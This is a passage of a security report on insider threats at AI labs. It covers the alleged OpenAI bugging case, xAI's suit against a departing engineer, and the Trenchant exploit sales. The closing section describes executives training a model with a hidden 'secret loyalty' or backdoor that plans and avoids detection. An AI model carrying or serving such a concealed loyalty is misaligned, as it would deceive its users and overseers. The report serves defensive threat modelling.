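Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 and worked on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at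 OpenAI* (2026).

Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it or take part in those meetings. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that only executives and their assistants could reserve the room.

About six weeks earlier, according to Gioino's account of the court papers, Alfozan had allegedly asked an AI assistant that OpenAI staff use at work which rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where outside partners usually met. Prosecutors also say he used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building the recorder. They did not charge her in the complaint.

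The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino, although ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then added a camera to the room. The FBI says this camera filmed Alfozan on 5 October walking in and checking behind the television.

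That same day he allegedly left a bag in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder, which they kept. After collecting the bag, he reported several items stolen but did not list a recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Some later reports have the order of events wrong. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

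Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge covers attempts, which matters because nobody could recover a readable file from the recorder's memory card, so the FBI could not say in October whether the device had captured anything. The complaint did not explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

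### Later filings and the fight over bail

Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Many allegedly include discussions of possible trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that he allegedly kept AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content, and that he had not attended many of the meetings. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

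If the recordings span the whole month, the device behind the television cannot have made most of them, because it was there for only about two days. The second recorder is one possible source, but finding it in a bag doesn't show that anyone had used it.

Prosecutors also say Alfozan used WhatsApp to discuss Saudi Arabia's AI plans with a member of the royal family and was in touch with the kingdom's communications ministry. According to Focal News, the royal told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". He was also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm.

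The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes prosecutors as saying that Alfozan meant to fly one-way to Riyadh on 12 October with his wife and son, who left without him after his arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay Alfozan's bond, whatever the amount, which Magistrate Judge Alex Tse called a "blank check".

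Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked again for his client's release in November. He wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that Rizk was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond.

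"There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan was to put up $500,000, with three long-term friends guaranteeing the rest. He had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, arguing that his Saudi ties still gave him reason to leave. Rizk says his client is complying with every condition and will not flee. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December to consider the request. Alfozan's trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Chhabria was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

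### Active conduct that yields information

If the allegations are true, Alfozan was an active non-violent insider. Hiding a recorder takes stealth, and nobody has accused him of using or threatening force. He would not count as passive, because the charge concerns how he allegedly tried to obtain information, not who would receive it. He could have been acting for himself, a future employer or a government.

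Once somebody else has heard a recording of a leadership meeting, the loss is as hard to undo as a researcher's phone call to a rival. A lab therefore needs two kinds of defence. Locks, cameras and room searches can stop someone from placing a recorder, as they would stop other active insiders. If those measures fail, the lab must work out who knows what and how soon they could use it, as it would after a deliberate leak.

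A recording gives a listener the exact figures and names that an informant might forget. It also leaves investigators evidence of what was taken. If the FBI really has dozens of recordings, OpenAI can find out which conversations they contain, whereas a lab whose researcher has talked may never learn what he or she gave away.

A hidden recorder fits the IAEA's description of an insider who fears identification more than detection, because whoever finds it does not immediately know whose it is. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to an employee. If the man filmed by the new camera was Alfozan and he was looking for the recorder, the footage is much more direct evidence. Investigators at Doel 4 could not catch the culprit on film this way because the culprit had left nothing there to come back for.

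The alleged bag fits the IAEA's assumption less well, because someone whose main fear was being identified would be unlikely to leave a recorder beside his own wallet. But the owner may have lost the bag by accident, and one mistake is poor evidence of how much risk he meant to take.

### Reaching beyond the job

A security planner who graded OpenAI's staff by job title would probably not have ranked product engineers near the top. These engineers build the features that customers use and may work with models only through an interface. They usually approve little on their own, and most know the security controls only as users. These facts about the job would not have led the planner to consider the executive conference room.

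Alfozan's job put him in the building and gave him a working knowledge of the company, but it did not give him access to the alleged target. He is said to have used a badge and the ability to ask where people meet, both of which nearly every employee has. A receptionist or a cleaner would also have had a badge, and a more plausible reason to be in the room.

This is a problem for any scheme that treats a job's permissions as the limit of what its holder can reach. Permissions describe the access an employer has granted, but an insider can try to gain more, and starts much closer to it than an outsider does. It would be more accurate to treat a job's grade as the minimum its holder can reach, and then consider what else is physically nearby.

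The grade of any one person in a meeting also doesn't determine how much a recorder there can pick up. An executive, who can be an insider threat in his or her own right, may know only part of a research plan. When several executives and a few researchers discuss the plan together, a recorder can give its owner more information than any of them had beforehand.

Nuclear plants deal with this partly by assigning security levels to areas as well as people. They put the most sensitive areas inside others, and a badge that opens the outer door doesn't necessarily open the inner one. An AI lab can do the same for its server rooms. Conversation is harder to confine because it happens wherever people meet, and holding every sensitive discussion in a guarded room would slow the lab's work. The lab could still protect a few rooms well and hold its most sensitive discussions there.

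Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had already listed surveillance from inside a building as a threat, though some of their experts had doubts about expensive physical protection. If prosecutors prove their case, it will be some evidence against those doubts, although a lock and a camera are not expensive for a frontier lab.

Job grades remain useful for the threat they were designed to describe. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, as a planner would hope of someone whose job gave him little access to the weights. OpenAI's statement does not contradict the later allegations, since a recorded meeting falls outside those three categories.

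### An employee with a state behind him

RAND's scale places lone insiders at OC3 and leading intelligence agencies' operations at OC4 and OC5, so an employee who secretly works for an intelligence agency does not fit neatly at any single level.

A lone employee must find out where the valuable information is, obtain equipment, interpret the results and find someone who wants them. A state could help with each step, and the employee would give it access to the lab.

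RAND's definitions allow for a state-backed employee, since an OC4 attacker may use insiders as well as hackers. But a lab that treats insiders as an OC3 threat may test its moderate defences against employees and its strongest against hackers, and test neither against an employee with an intelligence agency's help.

A lab could avoid this by recording access and backing separately. A product engineer working alone and one working for a foreign agency would then have the same access but call for different defences. Jobs with little technical access would look more important, since a state can supply the expertise those employees lack. The lab would also have to consider that a state might recruit more than one employee.

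Not all government backing raises the attacker's level. A government might offer an engineer a future job, pay for a flight, provide equipment or direct the operation. Equipment and direction increase what the engineer can do inside the lab, while a job offer may only increase the temptation. A flight abroad could make the engineer less afraid of being identified, as Ding's may have done. Also, not every government has an agency capable of OC4 operations.

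### What the allegations show about Saudi backing

Prosecutors have alleged contact with Saudi officials and practical help from them, namely the tickets and the offer of bail. They have not publicly alleged that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked Alfozan to record meetings, paid him to do it, supplied a recorder or received a file. Without at least one of those links, the case is not an example of an insider with OC4 resources.

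The contacts have other possible explanations. Saudi Arabia is trying to build an AI industry, so it has an obvious reason to court an engineer at OpenAI. Governments also sometimes help citizens arrested abroad who were not spying for them. If an official bought the alleged tickets before the arrest, they are harder to explain as ordinary consular help, but a government eager to bring an engineer home might pay for his family's travel. These explanations are no better proven than the prosecutors' suspicions.

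If anything, the alleged method makes it less likely that a well-equipped agency ran the operation. A professional service would not normally need a consumer chatbot's help with a recorder, or leave a second recorder in a bag with its owner's identification. An agency could still have received what an amateur collected, so the method is much weaker evidence about who might have benefited than about the resources behind the operation.

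When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats", but the only charge doesn't require a foreign link. The department had made a similar claim about Ding, but Chhabria rejected it in his ruling. Until prosecutors add a charge or produce evidence that a state directed Alfozan, a security planner should record Alfozan as an alleged lone insider at OC3 and treat state backing as an open question.

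The distinction matters more when a lab decides how much to spend on security than when it decides what to protect. OpenAI would want to stop a recorder in its executives' meeting room whoever planned to listen, but defences that stop one engineer's homemade device might not find equipment that an intelligence agency designed to stay hidden.

### Tighter access

In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers who commented on the arrest called for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. That advice applies better to the alleged uploads and photographs of confidential files than to the recorder, because OpenAI had already formally restricted the conference room to the right people. If prosecutors are right, the company lacked a way to enforce the restriction or to notice promptly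 that somebody had ignored it.

OpenAI's public statement mostly described its response. The company said it had fired Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI, and that it would keep supporting the investigation. The case has made public only one change to OpenAI's physical security, the camera it added to the room. By the IAEA's reasoning, the camera should deter this kind of insider if staff know it is there.

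Labs apply need-to-know rules to documents, but an internal AI assistant can combine individually harmless facts about rooms and calendars into a guide to where important people meet. OpenAI could limit what its assistant tells staff about executive meetings. That would work much better than treating every question about meeting locations as suspicious, because new employees ask where the meeting rooms are every day.

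## Departing employees: xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Employees who resign often keep their access for a few more days or weeks. Once it ends, they still know what they learned, and some may also have kept files. In August 2025 xAI accused one of its earliest engineers, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files shortly before he left for OpenAI. The accusation is unproven.

### What xAI says Li took

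According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li joined the company in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok and had access to components in every part of xAI's technology. A security planner could have inferred almost nothing about his access from his title, "Member of the Technical Team". In a young company, one person may do work that a bigger lab divides among researchers, platform engineers and administrators.

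In the summer of 2025 xAI helped Li sell about $7 million of his shares. He received the last of the money on 25 July, and xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled that day. He resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

In its complaint, xAI describes the files only in general terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's. xAI later alleged that Li had uploaded Grok's entire source code. It also said the stolen secrets could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, but xAI has an incentive to value its secrets highly because it is suing over their theft.

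xAI found the alleged copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that looks for data leaving the company. That was 17 days after the upload, a much shorter delay than in Linwei Ding's case at Google. Li had still been gone for ten days. Had xAI run the same review in the four days between his resignation and his departure, it could have confronted him before accepting his certificate.

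### Li's response and the court's orders

xAI says that Li met its lawyers on 14 and 15 August, with a criminal defence lawyer beside him, and admitted taking the files and trying to hide it. It says he also put this in a handwritten statement. On 18 August he agreed to let an outside expert copy his devices and accounts. By xAI's account, the passwords he supplied did not include the one for the most important account, which he had changed on the day xAI first wrote to him. His lawyer replied that he did not remember it.

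The day before xAI sued Li, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers, according to posts by Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, collected in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li learned that he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. He then refused to answer many of xAI's questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. A lawyer might well advise an innocent person under investigation to do the same, so his silence is poor evidence of guilt.

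At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it could force his client to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Judge Rita Lin issued the order that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, return any xAI material on paper, and list every place where he had stored the company's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI in any role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI had confirmed that its files had been deleted.

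A restraining order is provisional and does not settle whether Li stole anything. A week later Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question. She scheduled a December 2025 hearing on a longer-lasting order. In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) still described the theft as an allegation.

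OpenAI withdrew its job offer. It says it made the offer on 28 July and Li accepted by 1 August, but xAI says he accepted before he resigned. If OpenAI's dates are right, Li allegedly copied the files three days before he had a formal offer. That would weaken any suggestion that OpenAI hired him on condition that he bring the files, though it wouldn't make the copying innocent.

### The suit against OpenAI

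xAI sued OpenAI as well, in September 2025, alleging that its rival had recruited xAI's staff in order to obtain its secrets. It accused Li and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code. OpenAI argued that xAI had never alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. It also said that Fraiture had deleted whatever he downloaded before he joined.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid claim. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, xAI had to allege that OpenAI itself improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or was responsible for someone who did. Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not anything OpenAI did. "Mere possession of trade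 secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

xAI's best evidence that OpenAI had encouraged theft was timing. Two employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time they copied files. Lin accepted this but wrote that "there is no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", as the Daily Journal reported. People who are changing jobs talk to recruiters, and some of them may also copy files without the recruiter's knowledge.

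xAI also could not hold OpenAI responsible for Li as an employee, because he never started work there. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's earlier victory, an order keeping Li away from OpenAI, contributed to this. The order also removed the most likely way for his files to reach OpenAI, and so xAI's chance to argue that OpenAI had used them. This is still a good outcome for a security team, because preventing the use of a secret matters more than being able to sue over it.

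Lin also reasoned that if xAI won, a company could become liable whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job, even if nobody at the new company saw them. In March she refused xAI a six-month pause to look for more evidence, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI amended its complaint instead. In June she dismissed the suit again, this time for good, because xAI had presented routine parts of hiring, such as asking Li about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI gave notice of an appeal in July.

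### How a lab could prove that a rival used its secrets

xAI's lawyers had objected that they could not get evidence of OpenAI's conduct until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents. This is a real difficulty. A company that suspects a rival of using its code can't inspect the rival's systems, and it gets no right to do so until it has already made a plausible case.

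Companies in other industries have used evidence visible from outside a rival company to support claims that it used their trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, accused former staff of using its code at a new company. The new company demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently in that time. The new company had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The court granted a preliminary injunction. In another case, copied software contained the same peculiar bugs as the original.

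Such signs are harder to find in a frontier model. Every leading lab releases better models every few months, so a sudden improvement at one of them is weak evidence of theft. Beck Reed Riden adds that even the developers don't fully understand how their models work, but a lab's code history and experiment records should still show which training method its engineers used and when they adopted it. The main obstacle for a plaintiff is getting access to those records.

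A lab therefore can't count on suing a competitor to undo the loss. Its best chance is to act earlier, while it can still identify the files and who has them.

### OpenAI's allegation about a returning Apple employee

In a court filing dated 14 October 2026, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts on 2 June, the person's last day, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). The employee had joined OpenAI from Apple and returned to Apple after six months. The files allegedly concerned at least one unreleased device and included images of the hardware, manufacturing data and supplier details.

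OpenAI also alleges that the employee presented its plans to senior Apple leaders, including the vice president of operations in Asia. If so, Apple received the information, the kind of fact missing from xAI's suit. OpenAI's filing does not establish that Apple used any of it in a product.

Apple denies the claims. It says its internal review found no evidence to support them and that it has procedures to stop new staff from using a previous employer's secrets. Its lawyers reported finding no OpenAI files in the places where the employee kept work. They also said that nobody had told Apple about the alleged presentation and that they had asked OpenAI for details. By mid-October, no court had decided whether anyone had misappropriated anything.

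Apple had already sued OpenAI and several former Apple employees in July, alleging that they had taken confidential information to help OpenAI build hardware. OpenAI denies this. Each company now says the other benefited from a departing employee, and each has an interest in making ordinary recruitment look sinister.

### Why leavers fit the nuclear categories badly

Departing employees behave in many different ways, so no single nuclear category describes them all. If xAI's allegations are true, Li was an active non-violent insider, since he secretly copied files and then signed a false assurance. The former OpenAI employee's alleged file transfer would also be active. The alleged presentation to Apple, taken alone, would be passive, because it involved only giving information. A lab that labelled this person a "departing employee" would still not know which defence had failed.

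xAI's suit against OpenAI describes a wide range of conduct by the other people it names. According to Courthouse News Service, two kept work chats on their own devices and later shared information from those chats with a third party. One tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything.

Former employees can also reveal secrets from memory. Suppose a researcher deletes every file, joins a rival and six months later answers a colleague's question about an unpublished training method. This resembles the conduct of a passive insider, but the researcher is no longer an insider because they no longer have authorised access. The old employer can't monitor the conversation, and the colleague may not realise that the answer is secret.

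In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated risks that come from people, as opposed to hacking, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. The rating covers personnel risks as a group, but it should apply to former employees, because even the weakest attackers, the amateurs at OC1, can start a conversation with someone who used to work at a lab.

### Does a leaver fear identification?

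The IAEA assumes that an active non-violent insider will probably not risk being identified. An identified insider could lose their job, among other things, but someone who has already decided to resign has given that up. A departing employee may also expect the employer to stop monitoring them after they return their laptop.

Departing employees still have something to lose. Li lost his offer from OpenAI, and the restraining order temporarily barred him from generative AI work at any competitor. The risk of such losses was greatest because he was moving to a company that could itself be sued. Someone who retires, starts a business abroad or joins an employer that doesn't mind where its secrets come from would have much less to fear.

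If xAI's account is accurate, Li's behaviour is mixed evidence. He allegedly took steps to hide the copying, which suggests he did not want anyone to find out. But like Ding, he allegedly used his work laptop and accounts of his own, so he would have been relying on nobody checking the records in time, and a camera or badge reader adds little against someone who does that.

When an employee resigns, the lab at least knows when to look, whereas most insiders give no warning. In xAI's account the copying came three days before the resignation, and in OpenAI's account it came on the last day. A useful review would therefore cover the weeks before the resignation as well as the notice period, and would finish before the person left. It would also have to cover everyone who resigned, because a lab that examined only people joining a particular rival, or of a particular nationality, would miss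 others and treat honest staff unfairly.

### What a leaver may keep

A trade secret can be information in any form, including information someone has memorised. A former xAI engineer who recited an unpublished training recipe to a new employer could be disclosing a trade secret even without having copied any files. The engineer is free to use what is generally known in the field and skills gained through practice.

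In research, the boundary between an employee's skill and a former employer's secrets is hard to draw. An engineer who has spent a year fixing unstable training runs will be quicker to recognise the signs of trouble in the next one, and that is skill. The exact settings that fixed the problem at the old employer may be a secret. Knowing that a promising approach failed, which RAND's study counts as an insight, falls between the two. An engineer who knows this will avoid the approach at the new lab without telling anybody why, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could forbid that.

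Contracts don't make the line much clearer. xAI's agreement with Li covered "know-how" and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Read literally, this wording could cover most of what an engineer learns at xAI. A company has an obvious reason to write the clause broadly, but a security team that used it as a threat model would have to treat every resignation as a theft.

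The restraining order against Li shows a workable compromise. It forbade him to use or disclose xAI's confidential information, but it allowed him to return to AI work, even at a competitor and with everything he remembered, once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. The weakness was that this gave xAI some control over when he could start work for a competitor. The order limited that control by expiring on 7 October 2025 unless the judge or the parties extended it.

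### The case for letting people move

California's public policy is against non-compete clauses, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all have major operations in the state. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer argues that a former employee in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden traces this rejection to a 2002 decision, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, in which the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete.

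There are good reasons for that policy. Employees who can leave have more power to bargain over pay and conditions, and they can take their skills where they will do the most good. Engineers who change companies carry general knowledge with them, so fewer teams waste months on problems that others have already solved. New companies need experienced staff, and xAI could hardly have built a frontier model within two years without people who had learned the work elsewhere. Mobility can also help with safety. A researcher who thinks an employer is careless can resign without leaving the field, and people who know a good method for testing models can bring it to their next employer.

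Mobility also has drawbacks. A lab that expects its discoveries to leave with its staff may invest less in making them, or compartmentalise its research more strictly. When know-how spreads faster, it also helps labs with poor safeguards catch up. These drawbacks matter more if a few insights make the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one, and less if several labs would have found the same insights within months.

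Even so, non-competes would be a blunt security measure. They would keep honest engineers out of work but wouldn't stop a dishonest one from copying files, and a foreign government that wanted a lab's secrets would have no reason to respect them. Controls on files burden innocent employees less.

The lawsuits don't show how often people move between AI labs. The eight engineers and executives in xAI's suit left in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI, but xAI listed only the departures it considered suspicious. Working out a rate would mean counting everyone who changed labs in 2025 and 2026, including those nobody sued, and comparing the total with the number of staff at each lab. For the same reason, the list can't show what share of departing employees take files.

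## Managers and security staff: the Trenchant exploit sales

Most insiders in public cases at AI labs have been engineers and researchers. xAI sued OpenAI over departures that included executives, but the judge dismissed the suit. No court appears to have convicted an executive or security employee of a frontier lab of stealing from or sabotaging an employer. The lack of convictions is weak evidence that executives and security staff can be trusted, because few people hold these jobs and those who do are unusually well placed to hide a theft.

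A well-documented case of a senior insider comes from Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant looks for flaws in software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into phones and computers. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Trenchant sells its tools to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, who became its general manager, sold eight components of these tools to a Russian broker.

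Like an AI lab, Trenchant depends on files that foreign intelligence services want and that a thief can copy without removing the original. It keeps its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. A lab that serves a model to the public can't isolate the model as completely, so Trenchant had the stronger defence in this respect.

### What Williams sold

Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, on a team that tested security products for government use. By 2016 he had joined one of the companies that later formed Trenchant. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he used his access to the secure network to steal exploit components from April 2022 to August 2025.

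He sold them under the name John Taylor to Operation Zero, a broker that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. The cybersecurity news site Zero Day reported the terms from court papers in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). His first contract was for about $240,000, and one from December 2023 was for $2 million. He also agreed to provide at least three months of follow-on support at $10,000 a month. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received about $1.3 million.

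Trenchant paid Williams more than $2.25 million over the same period, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Prosecutors said he wanted a more luxurious life. Williams told the court he had been suffering from depression and burnout, and his brother described financial pressure. His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had chosen the ones he thought least likely to cause harm. The lawyer also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew the broker would resell the tools to a government. But Williams kept selling after he recognised his own code in use by a South Korean broker, so by then he knew he had no control over where the tools went.

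He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, more than seven times Linwei Ding's sentence for the same kind of offence. She said that stealing from a company that sells such software to governments "necessarily implicates national security", according to the Department of Justice. The court later raised his restitution from $1.3 million to $11.3 million, Zero Day reported. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, the loss he had admitted causing. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

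### The inquiry Williams oversaw

Trenchant made Williams general manager in October 2024. The same month, the FBI warned the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly used an air-gapped device to access the internet. Trenchant gave these findings to the FBI in November.

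In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to the London office for what he expected to be a team-building exercise. Instead Williams told him, by video, that the company suspected him of working for somebody else and was suspending him. Trenchant took his devices and later fired him. He learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He told the news site TechCrunch that he had taken nothing, worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome.

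Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the company blamed this man for what Williams had done. The public record shows that Williams oversaw the company's inquiry. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* raises the possibility that he steered it to blame the man, but points out that the court documents don't address this. The documents also don't reveal whether the stolen tools included any for Chrome.

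In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth component, which he delivered days before he met the FBI. On 2 July he told agents how an insider would most likely have copied code from the network without setting off an alarm, and he later admitted that he had used this method himself. He confessed at a second interview on 6 August, after the agents showed him his contracts with the broker, receipts for the cryptocurrency payments and evidence that he had used the anonymous email accounts.

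All the evidence that Zero Day lists from that interview concerned Williams's dealings with the buyer, which Trenchant's logs would not have recorded. The FBI had also begun its own investigation without relying on the company's. If it had accepted the internal findings, Williams might have kept his job.

### Why authority mattered

In the IAEA's terms, Williams was an active, non-violent insider who committed protracted theft. He also worked with an outsider, the broker, who may not have known who Williams was or where he worked. His motive was money. Nobody has shown that a state gave him equipment or instructions, so his own skill and position seem to have been enough.

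Williams was able to steal the exploits because he had "super user" rights, which let him view all the data, activity and logs on the secure network. Public accounts don't explain when he got these rights or what post he held in April 2022, so he may have gained them through an earlier promotion. But he didn't need the top job to steal, since he had been selling exploits for two and a half years before he became general manager.

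Williams's authority became more important once the company knew about the leak. Someone who oversees an inquiry can influence which questions the investigator asks and whom the company suspects, and usually hears about progress first. Subordinates who collect a suspect's laptop on the manager's orders will believe they are helping to catch the thief. Even if Williams did none of this deliberately, his position meant that a natural suspect was overseeing the investigation instead of being investigated.

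It may also explain why he kept selling. He used a false name and stripped the code of details that could identify him or Trenchant, as the IAEA would expect of someone who fears identification. Yet he made another sale when he knew the FBI was investigating. Someone who has supervised the search for the culprit and can read the logs may think he can tell how close anyone is to finding him. Williams misjudged this because the FBI was collecting evidence he could not see.

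A senior insider with no technical access can ask someone who has it to make an exception. Suppose an executive tells an administrator that a new partner urgently needs a file. The administrator, believing the partnership is genuine, copies the file, and the log records the administrator's name. The administrator has become an unwitting insider, like the staff who obey a fake delivery order in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager. Authority is the decisive attribute for a senior insider because it lets one person use the access and knowledge of others, who may then take the blame. Williams is not known to have used this method, and his super-user rights made it unnecessary.

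### Executives and security staff

Williams had the powers of both an executive and a member of the security staff, two roles that a security planner should consider separately. An executive usually has broad authority and little technical access. Security staff can seldom give orders to other departments, but they know which alarms exist, who monitors them and what the records contain, and some also maintain those records.

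An executive depends on other people's cooperation, so the best protection is to let those people check unusual requests with someone outside the executive's chain of command. Executives also rarely need an account that can read everything, and a lab can refuse to provide one without implying distrust.

If the same security team runs the systems, writes the alarms and stores the logs, a dishonest engineer on that team can remove evidence of their own conduct without help. Sending a copy of the logs to a system that another team controls makes this much harder. An internal investigator can close an inquiry early without tampering with anything, by writing a plausible report.

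Companies also rely on managers and security staff to explain what went wrong. When the FBI wanted to know how someone could have taken Trenchant's code, Williams was an obvious person to ask because he knew the network well. Investigators will always need such expertise, but they can consult more than one expert and not let any of them decide who should be ruled out as a suspect.

Trenchant could have kept Williams out of the inquiry without suspecting him, by listing everyone who could reach the stolen code and giving oversight to somebody not on the list. In a small specialist company, that might rule out everyone with the right skills, but Trenchant had a large parent company and could also have used outside investigators. A young AI lab with no parent company would have to arrange for outside investigators before a leak, since its leaders might otherwise choose who investigates them.

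### Who holds these powers at an AI lab

The published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic cover who decides on safeguards or approves access to the weights. Labs appear to have disclosed much less about who may alter a log, approve a change to training data or investigate a chief executive. Those powers would matter most in a case like Williams's. A board committee can restrain an executive only if it hears from people whose careers that executive does not control.

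In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They make this point about senior leaders in general and do not tie it to any lab's actual rules. Williams's case supports the concern about internal reviews but provides little evidence about overrides, because he already had the access he needed.

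### Leaders who want a loyal model

Williams took his employer's products and sold them. The leader of an AI lab might do more harm by changing whose interests the model serves than by stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne call the most dangerous version a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model works towards somebody's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. An attacker might instil this loyalty or a simple backdoor by the same method, so they distinguish the two mainly by the model's ability to plan and avoid detection.

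In their account, a sudden, large lead in capability could tempt a lab's chief executive or chief technology officer to have staff train a model to favour him or her. The executive might then use the model to influence policy or run agents that pursue private aims. Government departments and companies would adopt the model for ordinary work without knowing about its loyalty.

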